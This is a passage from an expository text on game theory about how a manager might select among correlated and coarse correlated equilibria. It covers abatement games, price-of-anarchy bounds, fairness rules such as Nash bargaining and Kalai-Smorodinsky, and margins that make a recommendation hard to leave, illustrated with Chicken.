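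Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2017) point out the same improvement in *Coarse Correlation and Coordination in a Game*, using a version of the game with 5s in place of the 7s. Each player's expected payoff is 3 in the Nash equilibrium, $10/3$ with the three-way lottery and 3.5 with the coin.

### Two countries cutting emissions

The gain can be much smaller in games that economists use to model real problems. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Coarse Correlated Equilibria in an Abatement Game*, study two countries that each choose how much pollution to abate. If they choose $q_1$ and $q_2$, country $i$ gets

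$$u_i = (q_1+q_2) - 2(q_1+q_2)^2 - q_i^2.$$

Each country benefits from the two countries' total abatement, with diminishing returns, but pays only for its own. In the Nash equilibrium, each abates 0.1 and gets a payoff of 0.11, for a total payoff of 0.22. The highest possible total payoff is $2/9$, about 0.2222, reached when each abates $1/9$. But a country that expects the other to abate $1/9$ would rather abate about 0.093 and save some of the cost.

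No CE improves on the Nash equilibrium. The abatement game is a potential game, meaning that a single function of $q_1$ and $q_2$ measures what either country gains by changing its own abatement. This function is smooth and concave, so the Nash equilibrium is the only CE, by a 1997 theorem of Abraham Neyman.

Some CCEs improve on it. In the best one, a fair coin flip determines which country abates $(11+\sqrt3)/104$, about 0.122, and which abates $(11-\sqrt3)/104$, about 0.089. Each country's expected payoff is about 0.1106, and the total is $23/104$, about 0.2211. A country that stays out does best by abating $5/52$, which gives it the same expected payoff as signing up.

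The coin works because the uncertainty it creates does more harm to a country that stays out. A country that signs up doesn't know its own share, but total abatement is the same whichever way the coin lands. A country that stays out knows its own abatement but not the other's, so the total varies. If $V$ is the variance of one country's abatement, the uncertainty lowers the expected payoff by $V$ for a country that signs up, through the term $q_i^2$, and by $2V$ for one that stays out, through the term $2(q_1+q_2)^2$. This difference lets the manager ask both countries for slightly more abatement than in the Nash equilibrium and still have them sign up. With a general payoff of $a(q_1+q_2)-b(q_1+q_2)^2-cq_i^2$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants, the two reductions are $cV$ and $bV$. The coin can therefore help only if $b>c$, and Moulin and colleagues prove that otherwise the Nash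 equilibrium is the only CCE.

The best CCE closes about half the gap between the Nash total and the highest possible total, but that gap is only 1%. By Moulin and colleagues' formula, the gain over the Nash total is at most 0.6% for all values of $b$ and $c$. They argue that half a percent can be a lot of money when countries are paying. Even so, a manager who has to persuade governments to give up their decisions in advance might reasonably ask whether the gain is worth the trouble.

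*Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014), by the same three economists, shows that the gain can be substantial in two other games with quadratic payoffs. In one, players contribute to a public good, and in the other, two firms choose how much to produce. A doctoral thesis, *Coarse correlated equilibria in duopoly games* (Sen Gupta, 2014), shows that a lottery over two joint actions reaches the greatest total in all these quadratic games.

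With $n$ players the manager can still reduce the problem to a few numbers. Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2022), in *Equilibrium design in an n-player quadratic game*, consider lotteries that treat all players alike. This costs nothing in a symmetric game, because the manager can average a lottery over all the ways of swapping the players without changing the total. Three quantities then matter: the mean $\alpha$ of one player's action, the mean $\beta$ of its square, and the mean $\gamma$ of the product of two players' actions. In the abatement game with $n$ countries, the lottery is a CCE if and only if

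$$\max_{z\ge 0}\Big\{\big[a-2(n-1)b\alpha\big]z-(b+c)z^2\Big\} \;\le\; a\alpha-(b+c)\beta-2(n-1)b\gamma,$$

where $z$ is the amount that a country would abate if it stayed out. Each country's expected payoff is $na\alpha-(nb+c)\beta-n(n-1)b\gamma$. The manager therefore searches over three numbers instead of over every possible lottery. Again there is nothing to find if $c>b$.

### A manager with a different goal

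An environmental agency might care more about total abatement than about the countries' payoffs. It can maximize abatement under the same constraints, but the recommended distribution is then very different. In the two-country example, the agency would toss a coin to choose which country abates about 0.306 while the other abates nothing. According to Dokka and colleagues, total abatement is then 53% higher than in the Nash equilibrium, but each country's expected payoff is about 35% lower.

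A country that refuses to sign up alone still faces a partner that abates either 0.306 or nothing, so it can expect at most about 0.072, the same low payoff as it would get by signing up. If both countries refused and played the Nash equilibrium, each would get 0.11. A CCE rules out only gains from refusing alone, so the agency would be relying on the countries not to talk to each other.

An agency could more defensibly maximize abatement while keeping the countries' payoffs at least as high as in the Nash equilibrium. It could then raise abatement by 11.5%, compared with almost 6% under the lottery that maximizes the countries' total payoff. An earlier version of the work, *Equilibrium Design by Coarse Correlation in Quadratic Games* (Dokka, Moulin and colleagues, 2020), puts the limit for any two-country game of this kind at 25%. The gain shrinks quickly as the number of countries grows.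 In simulations with $c/b=0.78$, it was about 8% with three countries, 2% with ten, and less than 0.1% with a hundred.

Whether the agency should maximize the two players' total payoff depends on who else the pollution affects. That total leaves out everyone else, just as the landlords' total left out their renters, so maximizing it is hardly impartial if abatement mostly benefits other countries.

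### Why the answer is rarely a Nash equilibrium with many randomizers

The players' total payoff and the probability of a crash are both linear objectives, and a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the set. A Nash equilibrium that is not a corner can therefore at best tie with one. Rudov and colleagues showed that a regular Nash equilibrium is a corner of the set of CEs if and only if at most two players randomize. A regular equilibrium changes only slightly when the payoffs change slightly, and in a generic game every Nash equilibrium is regular.

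The reason is easiest to see when $k$ players each randomize over two actions. They produce $2^k$ joint actions, and the manager can shift probability among them. The shift must satisfy $2k$ equations to keep every player indifferent, and one more to keep the probabilities summing to one. That leaves at least $2^k-2k-1$ independent directions, which is 1 for three players and 7 for four. The manager can move slightly either way along each direction, and if a linear objective falls one way, it rises the other. So unless the objective is constant along all of them, the manager can improve on the Nash equilibrium even if they know only how many players randomize in the game.

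The theorem is about CEs, but every CE is also a CCE, so a Nash equilibrium that is not a corner of the set of CEs cannot be a corner of the set of CCEs. The larger set also gives the manager more distributions to choose from when trying to improve on that equilibrium.

With two randomizing players, the count gives no free direction, and the mixed Nash equilibrium of Chicken is a corner, so some linear objective favours it. One example is the probability that both drivers do the same thing, which is $5/9$ under the mixed equilibrium and $1/2$ under the 5.25 lottery. But it is hard to see why a manager would want to maximize that probability. Both drivers prefer the 5.25 lottery, so no weighted sum of their payoffs favours the mixed equilibrium.

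When enough players randomize, the manager can make all of them better off. Rudov and colleagues prove that this is possible in a generic game with $n$ players if at least $8+\log_2 n$ of them randomize. In a game with a thousand players, 18 randomizing players are enough.

They also construct the best equilibrium for a large group in which each person decides whether to join something, such as a protest. Staying home pays 0. Joining pays $8\theta(1-\theta)-1$ if a share $\theta$ of the group joins, which is positive when the share is between about 15% and 85%. In every Nash equilibrium of a very large group, payoffs are close to zero, because people keep joining until it is no longer worthwhile. A manager can do much better by asking a random 65% to join with probability 0.77 and otherwise asking nobody, which gives an average payoff of about 0.41. People told to stay home would like to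 join when 65% of the group does, but they can't tell whether the others are joining or nobody is. If people always obeyed, the manager could have about 60% join every time, for an average payoff of 0.55. Since each person has only two actions, letting people commit to the recommendation before hearing it would not help.

### When even the worst equilibrium is tolerable

A manager needs to look for the best total only if the equilibria's totals differ much. Computer scientists measure how bad an equilibrium can be by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For many games, they can bound this ratio without finding any equilibrium.

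The method uses a property called smoothness, which Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, explain and extend. Let $J_i(a)$ be player $i$'s cost and let $C(a)$ be the sum of these costs. The game is smooth if there are numbers $\lambda>0$ and $\mu<1$ such that, for any two joint actions $a$ and $a'$,

$$\sum_i J_i(a'_i,a_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\, C(a')+\mu\, C(a).$$

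The left side adds up what each player would pay by switching alone from $a$ to their part in $a'$. Now let $a'$ be the cheapest joint action, and draw $a$ from any CCE. No player can expect to save by staying out and always playing their part in $a'$, so the expected total cost is at most the expected value of the left side. If $\bar C$ is that expected cost, it follows that $\bar C\le\lambda C(a')+\mu\bar C$, and therefore

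$$\bar C \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(a').$$

The argument considers only fixed deviations, which is why the bound covers every CCE as well as every Nash equilibrium.

Congestion games are the standard application. Each driver picks a route, and the delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it. If this delay grows linearly with the number of drivers, the inequality holds with $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$, so the expected total delay in any CCE is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

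Chandan and colleagues give an example with three drivers that reaches this limit. Each of six roads has a delay equal to the number of drivers on it, and each driver can take either a route of two roads or a route of three. If all take their short routes, no two share a road and the total delay is 6. If all take their long routes, three of the roads carry two drivers each and the total delay is 15. Yet no driver gains by switching alone, because the delay on the short route would then be 5, the same as on the long one. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, so the manager's choice determines whether the total delay is 6 or 15.

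The choice of CCE can matter more when delays rise steeply with traffic. If delays grow with the square root of traffic, the total delay in the worst CCE is at most 1.5 times the minimum, so a manager who recommends an arbitrary CCE can't increase the total very much. If delays can grow with the cube of traffic, the bound is 41.5 times the minimum. Even when the bound is low, the choice can matter to individual drivers, because two CCEs with the same total can give a driver very different delays.

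The standard bound works best when the manager's cost is the sum of the players' costs. If the players' costs add up to more than the manager's, the bound is looser than necessary, and if they can add up to less, the method does not apply. Chandan and colleagues therefore add the difference between the manager's cost and the players' total to the left side of the inequality. The corrected condition still covers every CCE, so it also works for a manager whose goal is not to minimize the players' total cost.

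### Ties

In a constant-sum game, every joint action has the same total payoff, so the rule doesn't narrow the choice. With two players this is harmless, because each player gets the same payoff in every CCE. Each can secure a payoff, called the value of the game, by staying out, and the two values add up to the total. With three players, the choice of CCE can matter a lot. Suppose that an insurer with no decision to make loses whatever the two drivers in Chicken gain. The drivers' incentives are unchanged, and they can still get anything from 3.6 to 5.25 each in an even-handed CCE. But the total is now always zero, so the rule gives no reason to recommend one of these lotteries over another.

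Ties also occur in less contrived games. At the crossing with traffic lights, the total is 1 whenever exactly one driver goes, so always giving row the green light gives the same total as alternating. In the 1978 three-by-three game, the manager can put any probability from $1/4$ to $3/4$ on middle-centre and the rest on bottom-right. The total is always 9, but row's expected payoff ranges from 3.25 to 5.75.

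Such ties are easily broken. Rudov and colleagues show that adding a tiny random bonus to each joint action rules out, with probability one, every equilibrium that isn't a corner. This is not much of a solution at the crossing, because if going alone were worth 1.01 to row and 1 to column, the rule would give row the green light every time and column would never move.

It seems better to break ties with a second criterion. Jiang and Leyton-Brown describe a linear program that maximizes the payoff of the worst-off player:

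$$\max_{p,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a)\ge t \ \text{ for every } i,$$

together with the equilibrium conditions. A manager can first find the greatest total, then add the requirement that the total stay at that level, and solve this program. At the crossing the result is to alternate the lights equally, and in the 1978 game it is the fair coin, which pays each player 4.5. But the second step only breaks exact ties. If going alone is worth 1.01 to row, there is no tie left to break, and row still gets every green light.

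Applying two criteria may still leave more than one distribution. Forges and Ray describe a version of Chicken in which each driver gets 2 if they crash and 14 if both yield. If only one dares, that driver gets 17 and the other gets 11. The total is 28 unless they crash. After applying both criteria, the manager can still give each outcome in which only one driver dares any probability from $1/5$ to $1/2$, as long as the two outcomes are equally likely and both drivers yield the rest of the time. Each driver expects 14 under all of these distributions, so a rule based only on expected payoffs cannot choose between them.

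## Recommend the distribution that divides the gains fairly

At the crossing with traffic lights, a manager who gives row every green light achieves the same total payoff as one who alternates. With row always on green, column never moves and gets a payoff of zero. Column would still sign up, because a driver who stays out can only wait, which also gives zero, or drive into row. So the equilibrium conditions and the greatest-total rule both allow the manager to give column nothing.

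A player who has to commit in advance can reasonably ask why the manager chose this distribution. Having the greatest total payoff is a poor reason if another distribution has the same total and treats that player better. A fair division might also make people more willing to follow their recommendations, though that would have to be tested.

### Four rules

Let $v_i(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff under the distribution $p$. Let $d_i$ be the player's payoff at the fallback point, which is what the players get if they don't agree on a distribution, for example because an earlier manager's lottery stays in force. Player $i$'s gain is then $v_i(p)-d_i$. Each rule tells the manager to choose the CCE that maximizes a different quantity:

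| Rule | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Highest minimum payoff | $\min_i v_i(p)$ |
| Equal gains | $\min_i\,[v_i(p)-d_i]$ |
| Nash bargaining solution | $\prod_i\,[v_i(p)-d_i]$ |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $\min_i\,\dfrac{v_i(p)-d_i}{b_i-d_i}$ |

The first rule is the program for the worst-off player that Jiang and Leyton-Brown describe, used here as the main criterion rather than to break ties. The last three rules consider only CCEs that give every player at least the fallback payoff, and $b_i$ is the most that player $i$ gets in any of these CCEs. They also assume that some CCE makes every player strictly better off than the fallback. Kıbrıs (2008) surveys these three rules and the theorems behind them in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

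The equal gains rule maximizes the smallest gain because requiring exact equality can make both players worse off. If row gained three times as much as column in every equilibrium, the gains could be equal only if both players stayed at the fallback. Maximizing the smallest gain would instead select the equilibrium that is best for both. The two approaches usually give the same answer when the manager can trade one player's payoff against the other's, as in Chicken. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule applies the same idea to each player's gain as a share of their best possible gain, so the shares are normally equal.

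Suppose that going alone at the crossing is worth 1.01 to row and 1 to column, and that without a manager the drivers play the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives each a payoff of zero. The greatest-total rule gives row every green light because row's payoff is 1% higher, whereas the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give each driver exactly half. The other two rules give row 100 greens in every 201 and column the other 101, so that both get the same payoff.

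### Chicken with an unequal fallback

If the fallback in Chicken gives both drivers the same payoff, all four rules select the 5.25 lottery, as the greatest-total rule does. The set of equilibrium payoffs is symmetric, and (5.25, 5.25) is the only symmetric pair that is Pareto-efficient within the set. The rules select different distributions when the drivers' fallback payoffs are unequal.

Suppose an earlier manager's lottery has row dare and column yield with probability 1/4, and otherwise draws from the 3.6 lottery. Row's expected payoff is $7/4+3(3.6)/4=4.45$ and column's is $2/4+3(3.6)/4=3.2$. This combined lottery is an equilibrium, so neither driver gains by abandoning it alone, and it stays in force unless both agree to replace it, though a new manager can offer both of them more.

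The relevant Pareto-efficient equilibria are the mixtures of the 5.25 lottery with "row always dares". Moving from the first to the second raises row's payoff by 1.75 and lowers column's by 3.25, so the payoffs along the way satisfy $13v_1+7v_2=105$, where player 1 is row. If $x$ is row's gain over the fallback and $y$ is column's, this becomes

$$13x+7y=105-13(4.45)-7(3.2)=24.75.$$

For equal gains, set $x=y$. Then $20x=24.75$, so each driver gains 1.2375 and the payoffs are about (5.69, 4.44).

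To find the Nash bargaining solution, the manager maximizes $xy$ while $13x+7y$ stays fixed. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so $13x=7y=12.375$. Row gains about 0.95 and column about 1.77, so the payoffs are about (5.40, 4.97).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule divides the gains in proportion to each driver's best possible gain. Row can gain at most $24.75/13$, about 1.90, when column gains nothing. Column's best equilibrium is a mixture of the 5.25 lottery with "column always dares". In those mixtures, row's gain $x$ and column's gain $y$ satisfy $7x+13y=32.25$, so column can gain at most $32.25/13$, about 2.48, when row gains nothing. The rule therefore requires $x/y=24.75/32.25$. Together with $13x+7y=24.75$, this gives gains of about 1.12 for row and 1.46 for column, and payoffs of about (5.57, 4.66). Each driver gets about 59% of their best possible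 gain.

| Rule | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Total | Only row dares | Only column dares | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 5.25 | 5.25 | 10.50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Highest minimum | 5.25 | 5.25 | 10.50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Nash | 5.40 | 4.97 | 10.37 | 31.5% | 22.8% | 45.7% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5.57 | 4.66 | 10.23 | 38.7% | 20.4% | 40.9% |
| Equal gains | 5.69 | 4.44 | 10.13 | 43.75% | 18.75% | 37.5% |

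Row starts with a lead of 1.25 over column. The equal-gains rule preserves all of this lead, and the highest-minimum rule removes it. The Nash rule reduces it to 0.43, because column loses almost two units for each extra unit row gains. Equal gains therefore leaves the drivers' payoffs furthest apart, although it may sound like the most egalitarian of these rules. A manager who thinks the old lottery was unfair to column has little reason to use the equal-gains rule.

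The manager could not single out any of the three unequal answers by giving the drivers different weights in the total. With weights of 13 for row and 7 for column, the weighted total is 105 at all three, and also at (5.25, 5.25) and (7, 2). Any other weights favour one end of the line between those two points, or a point beyond it.

### The axioms behind two of the rules

Multiplying the gains may seem an odd way to be fair. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not start from the product but derived it from four conditions on how two people should settle on a bargain:

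1. No other available bargain is better for both.
2. If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
3. Changing the units or the zero point of either person's payoffs doesn't change the bargain. This is scale invariance.
4. If some of the bargains that they did not choose become unavailable, and the one they chose is still there, they still choose it. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

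Only the product rule satisfies all four conditions. To prove this, we can choose units so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the largest product is at (1, 1). No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair into (1, 1) would produce a product above 1. So the available pairs fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no sum exceeds 2. The first two conditions require (1, 1) in that set. The fourth implies that (1, 1) is still the answer when the extra pairs are removed.

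Nash illustrates the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on the scales that Nash uses, but the scales are arbitrary, so Bill didn't necessarily do better. If all of Jack's numbers were doubled, Jack would gain 10, and the product of the two gains would double for every trade, so the same trade would still have the largest product. A rule that equalizes gains could select a different trade after the doubling, so it makes sense only if the manager can compare the players' payoffs. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) sorts selection rules by the comparisons they require.

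Most of the controversy is about the fourth condition. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to promise not to pursue any other, so losing the other options makes no difference. Critics object that an option can matter even if nobody takes it. If column could have had 5.68, column concedes something by accepting less, and may deserve something in return.

Suppose that in Chicken, with a fallback of (4.45, 3.2), a regulator forbids any distribution that pays column more than 5. Only the rules that select the 5.25 lottery had recommended such a distribution. The Nash answer remains (5.40, 4.97). But the Kalai-Smorodinsky answer moves from (5.57, 4.66) to about (5.71, 4.39), because column's best possible gain falls from 2.48 to 1.8. Column loses 0.27 under this rule, even though the rule had not recommended any of the forbidden distributions.

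Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the fourth condition with individual monotonicity. As Kıbrıs states it, a player should not end up worse off when more bargains become available and the other players' best possible payoffs stay the same. When there are two players, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies both this condition and the first three.

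The Nash rule violates it. Suppose that the available gains are (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and their mixtures, and that a new equilibrium then adds (100, 70). All the earlier gains are still available, and each player's best possible gain is still 100. But the largest product rises from 5,625 at (75, 75) to 7,000 at (100, 70), so under the Nash rule the row player gains 25 more and the column player 5 less. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both players would go from 75 to about 76.9.

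Both problems matter to a manager. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, row benefits from getting the manager to exclude lotteries that are very good for column, even if nobody would have used them. Under the Nash rule, column may want to stop the manager from discovering a new equilibrium. Which problem is worse depends on whether the players are more likely to argue over which lotteries to allow or to search for better ones. Equal gains avoids both problems, but it is not scale invariant. Kıbrıs gives Kalai's 1977 theorem, which characterizes equal gains by an even stronger monotonicity condition: no player ever loses when more bargains become available.

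These theorems also assume that the players can throw away any part of their gains. In Chicken with this fallback, the manager can produce the same effect by mixing in worse equilibria. Other games may have no equilibrium that lowers one player's payoff without changing the other's, so the theorems are a weaker argument for using these rules there.

Even when the axioms apply, the result may not look fair. Kıbrıs considers a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on EU imports. Both get zero if the talks fail. If the EU's payoff is $1-t$ and the candidate's is $t$, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both set the tariff at $1/2$. If the candidate is more risk-averse, with a payoff of $\sqrt t$, the tariff falls to $1/3$ under the Nash rule and to about 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In two-party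 bargaining, both rules generally favour a player whose opponent becomes more risk-averse, so a manager who used either rule would give a driver less for being nervous.

This is easier to accept if the rule is meant to predict what the players would negotiate, which is how Nash saw it. Later work supports the prediction in some settings. For example, two very patient players who take turns making offers reach approximately the Nash bargaining solution. A manager who recommends that solution saves the players from haggling, but an agreement reached through skilled haggling is not necessarily fair.

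### Before the draw and after it

All four rules judge a distribution by the players' expected payoffs. In Chicken, a coin flip between "only row dares" and "only column dares" gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.5, but one driver ends up with 7 and the other with 2. Nash accepted such bargains, noting that a fair agreement could use chance to decide who gains in the end.

If the drivers meet every day, the coin gives them similar totals in the long run. If they meet only once, the loser may take little comfort from having had an equal chance. A manager who cares about this could compare the average gap between the drivers' payoffs after each draw. It is 5 under the coin flip, 2.5 under the 5.25 lottery, in which both drivers yield half the time, and smallest, at about 2.2, in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The gap is small in that equilibrium partly because the drivers sometimes crash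 and both get nothing, which makes their payoffs equal.

It is better to look at the worst-off player in each outcome and maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\min_i u_i(a).$$

This rule takes the lowest payoff in each outcome and then averages, whereas the highest-minimum rule averages each player's payoff first. The average is linear in the probabilities, so the manager can still find the best distribution with a linear program. In Chicken, the 5.25 lottery has the highest value, 4, compared with about 3.56 for the mixed Nash equilibrium and 2 for the coin flip.

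But in the three-by-three game from the 1978 literature, this criterion selects top-left, where both players are certain to get 3. The fair coin between middle-centre and bottom-right, which pay (7, 2) and (2, 7), always leaves one player with only 2. Before the toss, both players would nevertheless prefer to take that risk, because each expects $(7+2)/2=4.5$ from the coin. With the Nash equilibrium as the fallback, all four fairness rules also select the coin.

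That seems hard to justify when the players have freely agreed to be bound by the draw. But their agreement matters a great deal in this game, because the loser of the coin flip has a complaint and would gain by disobeying, whereas in Chicken the loser still does best by yielding.

The manager also can't judge fairness only by the payoffs after the draw. At the crossing, somebody waits and gets zero in every outcome, so the worst-off driver gets zero whether the lights alternate or always favour row. To see that alternating is fairer, the manager has to compare expected payoffs.

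### Fairness rules in practice

Researchers who build learning systems have had to choose among correlated equilibria for some time. Greenwald and Hall (2003), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, studied agents that play a game with many stages and estimate the long-run value of each joint action at each stage. The agents treat these estimates as a payoff table, select a CE of it, and use the resulting payoffs to update their estimates. Greenwald and Hall tried four selection rules:

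| Rule | What it maximizes | Result in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the players' payoffs | (5.25, 5.25) |
| Egalitarian | The lowest player's payoff | (5.25, 5.25) |
| Republican | The highest player's payoff | (7, 2) or (2, 7) |
| Libertarian | Each player's own payoff, separately | Both dare: (0, 0) |

Under the libertarian rule, each player finds their own favourite equilibrium and plays their part in it. In Chicken, row's favourite has row daring and column's has column daring, so both dare and they crash. Because the players' parts can come from different equilibria, the rule doesn't really select one. The republican rule does, but in Chicken it needs a tie-break to decide which driver to favour.

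*Correlated Equilibria in Competitive Staff Selection Problem* applies such criteria to a recruitment game and shows that the egalitarian optimum may not be at a corner of the set of equilibria. The egalitarian criterion maximizes the lowest payoff, which is not linear in the probabilities because the worst-off player can change. Cutting the set in two where the players' payoffs are equal solves this, because the same player is always worst off within each half and the objective is linear there. The cut creates new corners to check, one of which is the fair coin between the two one-sided outcomes. At the crossing with traffic lights, the egalitarian answer is a new corner of this kind.

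*Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) introduces a different criterion, social fairness, which minimizes the difference between the highest and lowest expected payoffs. This criterion alone is too weak for a manager in Chicken, because the difference is zero under both the 5.25 lottery and the 3.6 lottery, even though the 3.6 lottery is worse for both drivers.

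Li and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, use the Nash bargaining solution to train agents that negotiate over books, hats and basketballs. They maximize the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which has the same maximum as the product but is concave, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill can't get stuck at a local peak. When their agents negotiated with people, the product of the gains was comparable to what people achieved with each other. Li and colleagues also apply the rule to CEs and CCEs, where it determines the players' payoffs but not always the distribution. The manager may therefore still need a tie-break, as in the version of Chicken where many lotteries pay both drivers 14.

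The closest precedent for the comparison in Chicken is *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026). In it, two agents each want to reach their own destination quickly. At certain points on the map, such as a gate, both get through faster if they arrive together. Each agent would like to travel together for the part of the route that suits it best, so there can be several Nash equilibria, some better for one agent and some for the other. Shedlezki and Agmon let the agents agree on a lottery over these equilibria, and such a lottery is a CE. They choose the lottery by the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, equal-gains and greatest-total rules. If the agents don't agree, each takes its fastest solo route.

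They tested the rules on randomly sampled routes across standard grid maps. In one typical setting, 70% of locations allowed cooperation, and passing through one alone took on average ten times as long as passing through together. Among the cases with more than one equilibrium, the average results were:

| Rule | Travel time as a share of the solo time | Total time above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
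| Greatest total | 39.4% | 1.6% |
| Nash | 39.4% | 1.7% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 40.2% | 3.5% |
| Equal gains | 40.2% | 4.0% |

Total time was 11% above the lowest possible in the worst equilibrium and 173% above it on the solo routes, so agreeing to cooperate mattered far more than which rule the agents used. The differences between rules were larger on the shortest trips, where total time was 3% above the lowest possible under the greatest-total rule and 10% above it under equal gains. Shedlezki and Agmon conclude that agents can pursue a shared goal, such as the lowest total time, without giving up much individually.

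The averages support this only for a typical agent. If one agent saves ten minutes more and the other ten minutes less, the average hardly changes, although the fairness rules are supposed to address this difference. The study also considers only lotteries over Nash equilibria in which no agent randomizes. In Chicken, that restriction would leave only mixtures of (7, 2) and (2, 7), and the fairest of these gives each driver 4.5. The 5.25 lottery is better for both drivers, but the manager can find it only by searching the whole set of correlated equilibria.

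## Recommend the distribution that is hardest to leave

In Chicken, the 5.25 lottery is the best choice under the greatest-total rule and, when both drivers have the same fallback, under every fairness rule. Its weakness is that a driver who hears "yield" gains nothing by obeying. Suppose the manager has measured the payoffs slightly wrong, and daring alone is worth 7.01 instead of 7. Each driver then expects 5.2525 from signing up and 5.2575 from staying out and always daring, but if both stay out, they crash.

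A manager who maximizes the total payoff will often recommend a distribution that leaves at least one player indifferent between signing up and some fixed action. If every player strictly preferred signing up, and the total were below the highest in the payoff table, the manager could raise it by shifting a little probability towards outcomes with higher totals, and nobody would leave. A small error or bribe can make an indifferent player leave.

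### What a margin costs

A player's margin is the expected payoff from following the distribution minus the payoff from the best fixed deviation. A manager who wants the players to have as much reason as possible to sign up can maximize the smallest margin:

$$\max_{p,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(a)\,\big[u_i(a)-u_i(k,a_{-i})\big]\ge t \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } k,$$

with the probabilities nonnegative and summing to one. This is another linear program. Its answer is never negative, because every game has a CCE and a CCE satisfies the conditions with $t=0$.

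In Chicken, let $x$ now be the probability of each one-sided outcome, and let both drivers yield the rest of the time. Each driver expects $7x+2x+6(1-2x)=6-3x$. A driver who stays out and always dares gets 7 whenever the other yields, for an average of $7(1-x)$, so signing up is better by $4x-1$. A driver who stays out and always yields gets $2x+6(1-x)=6-4x$, so signing up is better by $x$. The margin is the smaller of $4x-1$ and $x$.

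| Chance of each one-sided outcome | Payoff to each driver | Gain over always daring | Gain over always yielding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3/10 | 5.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 5.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2/5 | 4.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, a coin flip decides which driver dares. No lottery in Chicken makes the smallest margin larger, because a driver's gain over always yielding is at most the probability that only that driver dares, and the two drivers' probabilities can't both be above $1/2$.

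Between the 5.25 lottery and the 5 lottery, each driver gives up 0.75 in expected payoff per unit of margin. After that, each gives up 3 per unit, because the main temptation is now to always yield rather than always dare. Making the one-sided outcomes more likely quickly deters a driver from always daring, since the other driver then dares more often. It does much less to deter always yielding, which loses a driver only 1 each time the manager would have said "dare". If the manager requires a margin of at least $t$ for both drivers, the highest possible total expected payoff is $10.5-1.5t$ up to $t=1/3$ and $12-6t$ from there to $t=1/2$.

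So the coin flip is a poor choice unless the manager expects temptations between 1/3 and 1/2. If somebody might pay each driver 0.3 to stay out, the 5 lottery is already safe, and moving to the coin flip would lower each driver's payoff by another 0.5. It seems more sensible to estimate the likely temptation, require a margin that covers it, and then maximize the total payoff.

In some games, a manager can get a good margin without lowering the total. At the crossing with traffic lights, a coin flip over who goes maximizes both the total and the smallest margin, which is $1/2$. In a similar traffic game, Marris and colleagues find that a coin flip is also the strictest equilibrium in the entropy-based family they propose. They suggest that stricter equilibria might be more robust to uncertain payoffs. In the three-by-three game from the 1978 literature, a fair coin flip between middle-centre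 and bottom-right has the highest total in the table and gives both players a margin of 1.

A player's margin can be zero, though, even when the player would lose by acting differently, because the margin measures only how much the player values the manager's lottery. If the manager always tells row to dare, row does equally well by staying out and always daring, so row's margin is zero. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also has a margin of zero, even though each player would lose by cooperating.

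### Second thoughts

A large margin also offers no protection once the players know their recommendations. In a game from an online note titled *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax*, two players each choose one of four actions. The game is the same for both, and a player's payoff depends on their own action and on which pair of actions the other player chooses from:

| Player's own action | Payoff if the other plays 1 or 2 | Payoff if the other plays 3 or 4 |
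|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | −1 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 |
| **4** | −1 | 2 |

Action 1 always gives a player exactly 1 more than action 2, and action 3 always gives exactly 1 more than action 4, so actions 2 and 4 are strictly dominated. Suppose the manager tosses a fair coin and tells both players to play 2 on heads and 4 on tails. Each player expects 2 from signing up. A player who stays out expects at most 1.5, by always playing 1 or always playing 3. The lottery is therefore a CCE with a margin of $1/2$, as large as the best margin in Chicken, although it uses only dominated actions.

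The note compares signing up to opening a sealed envelope and obeying what is inside. The envelope is worth opening because it reveals which pair of actions the other player will choose from. Without it, a player guesses the right pair only half the time and loses 1.5 on average, while a player who obeys the bad recommendation loses only 1. But a player who could open the envelope and then choose freely would switch from action 2 to action 1, or from action 4 to action 3, and get 3.

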